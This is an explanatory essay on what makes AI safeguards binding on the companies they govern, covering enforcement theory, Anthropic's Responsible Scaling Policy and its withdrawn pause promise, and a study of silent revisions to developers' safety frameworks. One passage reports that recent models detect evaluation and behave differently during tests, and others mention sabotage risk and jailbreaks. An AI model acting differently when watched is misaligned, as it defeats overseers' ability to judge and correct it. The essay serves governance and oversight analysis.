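# What makes an AI safeguard enforceable against the actor it governs

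## What it means for a safeguard to bind the actor it governs

An AI safeguard is any rule, body, procedure or device meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. It can be a law, a company policy, a contract clause, an oversight board or a piece of hardware. The governed actor is the company, government body or AI agent whose conduct the safeguard should restrain. Many safeguards come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies typically publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how they test their models for severe risks and what they do when they find them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and describes voluntary commitments by the leading laboratories as the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems.

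The company that writes a safety framework also applies it and can usually rewrite it. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades whether this kind of promise restrains anyone, mostly with kings, debtors and thieves in mind.

### One promise and four conditions

Suppose a company promises not to release any AI model that fails a safety test, which measures how much the model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen. At first, the company's own staff run the test, its chief executive decides on the release, the results stay on its own servers, and nobody outside can do anything if it releases a failing model. Even if the promise is honest, the company can call a failing result inconclusive, move the pass mark or delete the promise from its website if the failure comes in the week that a rival launches.

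If an outside laboratory runs the test and announces the result, the company can no longer decide alone that a failure was a pass. This changes the trigger, which consists of the event or finding that brings a safeguard into operation and whoever decides that it has occurred. But the laboratory has no say over the release, so the company can still ship a model that fails.

Bounded authority is a power to act whose holder, scope and limits are stated in advance. For example, a review board might have the power to hold back a release for ninety days whenever the company reports a failure, and no other power. If the rule instead let the board step in "where appropriate", the company would argue about what was appropriate just when delay would hurt it most. Even a clear rule does not fully bind a company that appoints the board, because the company can also dismiss the board before the ninety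 days end.

Next, the laboratory deposits a dated copy of the promise and of every test result with an archive that the company does not run. These copies are a durable record, meaning evidence of what was promised, done or found that the governed actor cannot quietly change or withdraw. The company may still change its promise, but anyone can compare the new text with the old one.

The final element is an outside enforcer, someone the company does not control who can impose a consequence if the company releases the model anyway. This could be a regulator that can fine the company or a court that can order the model off the market. Without an outside enforcer, the worst the company faces is embarrassment.

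If any one of the four is missing, the rest lose most of their use. A regulator with large fines but no trigger waits for a failure that nobody is responsible for declaring. Without a record, the company and the regulator argue about what was promised. If there is a trigger, a board and an archive but no enforcer, the breach can only be documented.

Missing authority is perhaps the easiest gap to overlook, because there can be so much visible activity around it. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that this happens in the military use of AI research. Institutions produce ethics statements and impact assessments, but nobody has formal authority to block a harmful transfer, so each participant can disclaim control. In their toy model, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of actors in the chain and α is the chance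 that each further actor coordinates. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. With a binding veto it is 100%, but they assume that figure, so the model illustrates their argument and does not test it.

A safeguard's trigger is hard to enforce if people can't check whether it has been met. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that nobody can reliably check whether a country has kept an agreement to stimulate exports "as much as possible", so the parties may have to settle for a specified increase in exports, even though they wanted effort. Similarly, a promise to release only "safe" models can be tied to a test score, which people can check, although it is only a proxy for safety. When the governed actor is itself an AI system, this proxy can fail in a new way. Rost notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and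 adjust their behaviour, so a model can pass by behaving differently during the test.

### Why an actor might tie its own hands

The company's original promise was a self-controlled safeguard, which the governed actor can reinterpret, suspend or repeal on its own. The four changes together made it a binding safeguard, which the governed actor cannot set aside alone without others imposing a consequence.

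A company can gain by exposing itself to punishment for breaking a promise, because the exposure makes the promise credible. A commitment is credible when other people have reason to expect the actor to keep it even after keeping it has become inconvenient. Schelling illustrated this with corporate law. Textbooks list both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. Few people would lend to a corporation, or sign a contract with it, if they had no recourse when it defaulted, so Schelling called the right to be sued "the power to make a promise". An AI company gains in the same way if a hospital would buy its model only on the strength of such a promise, or if a rival would slow its own release in return for one. AI agents can also have trouble making credible promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists difficulty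 in forming credible commitments among the factors that can prevent gains to both sides when agents deal with each other or with people.

A promise does not bind its maker if the maker can repeal it, because the temptation to repeal it comes just when it needs to be kept. The standard example is Ulysses, who was tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Spinoza, in a passage quoted in Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), drew attention to the crew, who kept Ulysses tied up despite all his orders and threats. The rope would have achieved little if they had still obeyed him. A company's safety framework has the same weakness if its own management can vote to revise it.

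The best-known historical case is the English Crown's borrowing in the seventeenth century. Early in the century, the Crown raised funds through "forced loans", which it repaid late and never on the agreed terms. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives the example of a one-year loan of £111,891 taken in 1604–05, of which the Crown still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. With the Crown less free to break its promises, government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to believe the government would pay.

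*Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) argues that multiple veto points can make a promise more credible, but whether they do depends on the structure of partisan interests in a society. Parliament was useful to lenders because of who sat in it. Likewise, if members of the review board in the example hold shares that rise on the day of release, their veto adds little credibility.

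### Degrees of binding

A company's promises range widely, from those it can drop at will to those it cannot escape, and what holds the company to them varies across that range.

Reputation binds an actor least in the cases that matter most. Schelling thought it a potent means of commitment, sometimes the only one, but it works only if people know both what the actor promised and what the actor then did. North and Weingast found a second weakness in the finances of early modern states. A king had a reason to repay his loans if he wanted to borrow again, but he cared much less about future borrowing while fighting an expensive war for survival, and many defaults occurred under the strain of major wars. A developer that believes it is in a race for its existence has a similarly weak incentive to protect its reputation by keeping its promises.

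A contract lets another party take the actor to court, but that party can also release the actor, so a contractual safeguard is about as strong as the other party's unwillingness to waive it. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house wants to hold the price to $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. The seller can defeat this by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet.

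A company bound by a statute has no single counterparty it can pay to release it. It can lobby for repeal, or hope that the prosecutor is too busy to bring a case, but it cannot amend the law itself, as governments often can. North and Weingast observe that a rule works differently when the sovereign can readily revise it, even if the wording is identical. A statute that binds a company firmly may therefore bind the state that enacted it only loosely.

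Physical constraints work without anyone having to detect a breach. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, and trucks with a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, which makes it pointless to threaten the driver. But a lock blocks people with good reasons to open the door as well as those with bad ones, and someone has the key or the tools to cut through.

Over the years, Elster became more doubtful that people choose to bind themselves. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the change largely to a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors try to bind others, never themselves. Elster calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. The same suspicion is useful when any company asks for regulation, because the rule it proposes may mostly burden its competitors.

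### Answering to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, publishing test results, risk reports and descriptions of procedure under a safety framework does not by itself make a developer accountable.

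Scholars disagree about the last element. Some would say that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, arguing that this separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". The sanction can be a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined public image, and the forum need not impose it itself. Many ombudsmen can only expose problems and recommend remedies, leaving a parliament to apply the pressure. In the example, the laboratory that finds the failure and the regulator that fines the company can be separate bodies, provided the finding reaches the regulator.

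By this standard, a company that posts its test results online is only being transparent, because it chose what to post and no particular body is entitled to ask about the rest. Rost applies Bovens's conditions to existing arrangements and rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI as "strong", since the agency receives evidence before and after a device goes on sale, questions manufacturers, and can order recalls or withdraw permission to sell. Software that predicts reoffending for criminal courts is rated only "strained", because trade secrecy hides the method, and neither the developer nor the court system has to justify the software's errors in any structured forum. These ratings are one analyst's judgement.

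As Bovens stresses, accountability in this sense comes after the fact, when the actor explains what it has done. The review board's ninety-day hold applies before the actor acts. Both are useful, but the hold matters more for some AI risks. For example, once a company has put a model's files online for anyone to download, judging the company will not recover the copies.

### When a penalty is large enough to deter

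How large a consequence must be to deter an actor depends on how likely it is to be imposed. The standard economic treatment is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Stigler (1974) states its core idea in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. As a first approximation, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a $100 fine that is sure to be imposed.

Let C be what it costs the company to comply, S the sanction for a breach, and p the chance that someone detects the breach and punishes it. A breach saves the company C and costs it, on average, p × S. On penalties alone, then, the company complies when

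C < p × S.

Suppose that holding back the failing model would cost the company $200 million in lost sales. A fine of $1 million would not deter it, because even if the fine were certain, the company would be $199 million better off releasing the model and paying. Now suppose the fine is 3% of annual turnover and turnover is $30 billion, so that the sanction S is $900 million. If the probability p of incurring the fine is 0.3, the expected cost of a breach is $270 million, and the company does better to comply. If p is below about 0.22, the expected fine is less than $200 million, and the company releases the model. Legislators in California and the European Union have chosen maximum fines of roughly these two kinds, a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

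All four conditions affect p. If the laboratory has an 80% chance of catching the failure, the evidence then has a 75% chance of reaching the regulator intact, and a regulator with that evidence has a 50% chance of being both authorized and willing to act, then p is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3. If any of these probabilities is zero, p is also zero, and the size of the fine makes no difference.

Penalties have to rise with the harm. Stigler pointed out that if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Likewise, if a company owes the same enormous fine for a late report as for releasing a dangerous model, a company that has already missed the deadline has little left to lose. This limits how far raising the penalty, S, can substitute for raising the probability of detection, p, even though raising S looks cheaper because changing a statute costs nothing and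 raising p means paying investigators.

The inequality covers only fines, but a company may have other reasons to comply. If news of the breach were certain to cost the company $250 million in cancelled contracts, it would comply even if the fine were only $1 million. A company that defies a court order cannot pay a fine and carry on without risking heavier penalties. Losing access to a large market can also cost more than any fine. And some people keep promises because they think they should, so a company run by such people might hold back the model even with p at zero. Good conduct by itself is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard binds, and it may not last if the managers change.

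### Limits on the enforcer

An outside enforcer may be incompetent or unfair, a serious concern that the discussion so far has set aside. A regulator may misread a test and block a harmless model that would have helped patients. The company it oversees, or a rival, may capture it. A government that can halt releases could use that power against a developer whose politics it dislikes. James Madison described the general difficulty in a 1788 essay, reproduced by the National Constitution Center, in which he wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself.

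Stigler thought that agencies fail to take full account of the costs they impose on those they regulate, and that any real system will punish some innocent parties. Such mistakes also weaken deterrence. If the regulator fines compliant companies with probability q, the condition for compliance becomes C < (p − q) × S. In the example, a q of 0.1 lowers the right-hand side from $270 million to $180 million. The company now does better to release the failing model, even though the fine and the chance of punishing a real breach haven't changed.

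A binding commitment can also be a mistake. Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of AI agents, and suggest research into limiting the power to commit and keeping humans in the loop. A test that seemed sensible in January may measure the wrong thing by June, and a company that cannot depart from it will have to keep using it.

The enforcer's authority therefore needs limits as much as the review board's does. Sahoo and colleagues, who want vetoes over the military use of research, would tie them to thresholds set in advance, require collective decisions and allow appeals. They concede that hostile actors might still capture the veto. These protections can also weaken enforcement. Schelling, writing about threats, advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement in carrying them out, since every visible loophole makes the threat less believable.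 An appeal can rescue a company from a bad ruling, but it is also a loophole, because a company that can release its model while the appeal is pending can escape a good ruling.

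## Anthropic's promise to pause, and how it was withdrawn

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. In the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if it could not yet protect a model as well as the model's abilities required. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before reaching the capability levels at which it expected the promise to be hardest to keep.

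### How the trigger worked

The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. A chess program would be at ASL-1, and Claude at the time was at ASL-2. A model counted as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing its ability to replicate itself.

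Each level required stronger protections. At ASL-3, for example, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could release the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic could not test its models continuously. It planned to test a model whenever its "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. To allow for growth between tests, it aimed to have them trigger while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then grow fourfold before the next and remain below that level.

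If a test triggered and the protections for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and examine the model. It could resume if it concluded that the test had been too cautious, but only after writing new tests and amending the policy. If the model was near the next level, training would stay on hold until the protections were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

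In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind. A year later, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) more bluntly called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

### Who decided that a model had crossed a threshold

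Anthropic wrote the tests and interpreted the results. From October 2024, instead of relying on tests specified in advance, it required an argument that a model was still well below each capability threshold. As a precaution, the company would treat a threshold as crossed if staff could not make that argument. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made what Anthropic called the "ultimate determination" of whether the argument succeeded.

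The same two people decided whether the protections were good enough and settled any unintended ambiguity in the text. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on the policy, before a release, but they did not need the consent of either. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, which would check whether the company had followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

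The thresholds proved hard to apply. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal defence of the new policy (Karnofsky, 2026). In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk, mainly of help with chemical and biological weapons, was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

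In a second case, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, which then meant the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and dropped this threshold.

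By then Anthropic had already relaxed several rules. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to give the sixfold margin. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and dropped the margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each new level's tests by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025, when it switched on the ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the range of insiders those protections had to stop from stealing a model. Anthropic explained each change, and some explanations are persuasive. Rushed tests, for instance, are often worse. But when its conduct didn't match its rules, Anthropic itself decided whether to correct the conduct or the rules.

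### The escape clauses

In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help prevent. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible. Anthropic added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' language models did.

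The second version of the policy had a much wider clause, which was easy to overlook in a footnote to the rule on amending the policy. It allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. A competitor with weaker protections is likely in any competitive industry, whereas a rogue state on the verge of causing a global catastrophe is rare.

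### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Most of the demanding requirements are now recommendations. For example, Anthropic thinks that every developer of a model able to automate the work of large research teams should make a strong argument that the model will not enable a catastrophe, which would probably mean securing the weights against theft by states. Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it cannot make that argument itself.

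Some of Anthropic's promises still apply whatever competitors do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, including the classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers. It will report on its models' capacity for sabotage. Once AI can automate research on a large scale, it will keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even these commitments.

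Part of the promise to pause survives in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with high requirements and could lower them if others were careless, whereas it now starts with lower ones and raises them if others are careful or far behind. In a close race with even one careless competitor, neither promise to delay applies. Karnofsky thinks both the upsides and the downsides of these commitments are "pretty low".

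The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by launching research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither tests the Roadmap much, since launching a security project is far easier than making it succeed.

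Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, are the more substantial addition. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, the company must describe the threats, the evidence and the protections, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The new policy is stricter here than the old one, under which the company only had to consult the Trust before lowering its requirements.

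### When outsiders review a Risk Report

Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A report is significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust finds that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) stated that its current models did not yet require an outside review, although it was running pilots.

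The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost complete report and publish their opinion of it, including any criticism of the company. They cannot stop a release, and they normally see the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Karnofsky concedes that the threshold for a review should ideally be lower, and says it is high partly because of a shortage of time. He also worries about giving outsiders the credibility to criticize Anthropic based on secret information, because the company could hardly answer them in public.

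Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it redefined the threshold for automated research and clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the policy does not cover. Version 3.2 made the most important change to outside review. The Trust can now ask for a review of any Risk Report, public or private, so a review no longer depends on Anthropic first declaring a model highly capable. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

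Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, redefined automated research again. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version of its report, but it may limit the full report to as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. None of these versions restored the promise to pause. The closest statement in version 3.4 is that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

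### Anthropic's case against a lone pause

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot make AI safe by stopping, because the risk to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The pause would then greatly harm Anthropic and might leave the world less safe. The company acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

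In 2023, Anthropic hoped that governments would be helping by the time the hardest requirements applied, but it says policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth instead. Anthropic also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar.

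Karnofsky also argues that the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, though.

A little arithmetic shows why the pressure arises. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs a company D, and that failing to declare a real crossing will eventually cost it H, in scandal and lost business. If the company puts the probability of a crossing at q, it gains by declaring only when

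q × H > D.

If a pause costs $5 billion and the scandal would cost $10 billion, the company is better off keeping quiet unless it is more than 50% sure. If declaring costs only $500 million, because the only consequences are an awkward report and some extra precautions, it is better off speaking up once it is more than 5% sure. The difference matters most in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", where a company can neither show that the risk is low nor persuade anyone else that it is high. He expects AI companies to be in that zone for a long time.

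Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea. They wanted to push companies to improve their protections, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He believes the policy did lead to better protections. Anthropic's models became much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help with weapons, which required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky attributes most of the effect to everyone knowing that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. If he is right, a goal without the threat of a pause might work almost as well, though he calls this "very much an open question".

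### What readers thought Anthropic had promised

Karnofsky writes that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise its key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. This is a fair description of the second version, but it fits the first poorly, given the rogue-state example and the footnote about other companies' models. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had irrevocably bound itself.

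In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees using that image more than a dozen times to explain how firmly the policy bound them. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Forum recollections are weak evidence of what a company told people, but Williams and Freund also find that many readers took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), treats the episode as a matter of trust because the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

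A defender of the policy answered in the same thread that the old text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that changing the text was a separate issue. The critic replied that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment at any time. The defender had a point that the wording was clear, but Anthropic was free to delete it.

Critics also regret the loss of a warning signal. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have shown credibly that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to solve the collective-action problem. A company that gives up revenue is easier to believe than one that publishes a worrying report and releases the model anyway. Karnofsky expects that in the political climate of early 2026 a lone pause would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He agrees that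 a pause could be the best way to warn others in some future circumstances, but he opposes promising one in advance because he doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough.

### Whether honesty is better than an empty promise

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it on closer study. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third option, although they worry that other developers will copy the withdrawal without the added transparency, and that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

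This view has considerable merit. A promise that its maker will not keep can do harm because other people rely on it. Legislators, for example, might decide that they need not act. Anthropic gave them accurate information by admitting that it would not pause alone, and Karnofsky himself concludes, "We can't leave this up to the companies".

But the argument takes Anthropic's unwillingness to keep the promise as given, when it was partly Anthropic's own choice. Lenders are better off knowing in advance that a borrower will not repay, but they still do not have their money. Being candid also does not make a model that the company would previously have held back any less dangerous. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would ever pause.

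The three options also leave out letting an outside party decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The pressure Karnofsky describes arises because the company that makes this decision also pays for the pause. An independent laboratory would not have $5 billion at stake, so giving it the decision would ease the pressure without weakening the consequence. Anthropic recommends something similar for the industry, with third parties deciding which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

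An outside judge for Anthropic alone would not stop its rivals from overtaking it during a pause. The collective-action argument is therefore a serious reason against promising a long pause alone, but it does not apply to commitments that would delay the company only slightly. Williams and Freund suggest several, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

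Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The two people who would have had to declare a threshold crossed could therefore also propose removing the requirement to pause. The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic announced the change, which developers do not always do, and kept the old versions on its website, so anyone can see what it gave up. But because it withdrew the promise before crossing a threshold that would have made it choose between pausing and breaking its word, there was no breach to punish.

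Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. That difficulty was real, but it came from inside Anthropic, and he would like the next revision to be somewhat easier.

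## How often developers change their safety frameworks without saying so

Anthropic told the public that it was dropping its promise to pause, and explained why at length. It said less about the other changes to its safety framework. For example, it had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger protections than its basic level. Version 3.0 doesn't include that promise, and Anthropic didn't mention the omission in its announcement.

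*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers change their safety frameworks without saying so. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, gathered every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Five of the twelve had never issued a second version. For the other seven, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them.

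### What counts as a silent change

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, with wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A plain description such as "we test every model" counts as a strong commitment, because readers of a policy will take it as a promise to keep testing.

A change to a commitment is material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording that keeps the same force is not material. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not.

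Zhu then counted a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta, for instance, used to promise not to release a model that it rated as high-risk, and now allows release with sufficient mitigations. It listed this change in its changelog.

Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu counts this as partly announced, because readers learn that the schedule changed but not whether the discussions became more or less frequent. OpenAI silently dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of its framework kept only a discretionary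 clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change.

The silent revision rate comes in a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, Zhu found 61 commitments and five material changes. Four changes weakened the policy and one added to it. Anthropic had published a redline, a copy of the policy with every insertion and deletion marked. All five changes are visible in it, so both rates of unannounced change are zero.

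Without the redline, a reader would have had only the update on Anthropic's website and the changelog inside the document, which make three of the five changes clear. The fourth change concerns how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists this subject but not the direction of the change. The fifth concerns which models Anthropic compares an internal model with when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover it, and neither the update nor the changelog mentions it. The strict rate counts both the fourth and fifth changes as undisclosed, giving 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The lenient rate counts only the fifth, giving 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

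On its website, Anthropic described version 3.1 of its safety framework as "two minor updates" plus some smaller edits. The framework requires the company to record the differences from the previous version in the changelog. The changelog was incomplete by that standard, but the redline showed the changes it left out.

### How much developers left out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes, in prose or as a list. They contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of unannounced changes was therefore 30%, or 64% if partly announced changes are counted as unannounced.

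| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
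| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. They contained 88 material changes. Counting these changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. But the totals also leave out five Anthropic revisions that came with redlines, for which the rate is zero by definition.

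Writing more did little to help readers identify changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but a reader could identify only 28 of the 86 changes from it. Google DeepMind announced 14 of the 27 changes in its version 3.1 in 358 words. Developers that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish this firmly.

The rates also depend on what is counted. If a developer loosens three related promises and mentions only one, Zhu counts two unannounced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

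Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share that weakened commitments in one of these ways falls to just under half of all material changes. Whether a framework became weaker overall depends on how much each commitment matters, which Zhu did not try to measure.

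Under the strict rate, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. Under the lenient rate, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers thus mentioned the subject of a change about as often when they weakened their frameworks as when they strengthened them, but they were less likely to make the direction clear when it was a weakening. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". It replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates", which is harder to check, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

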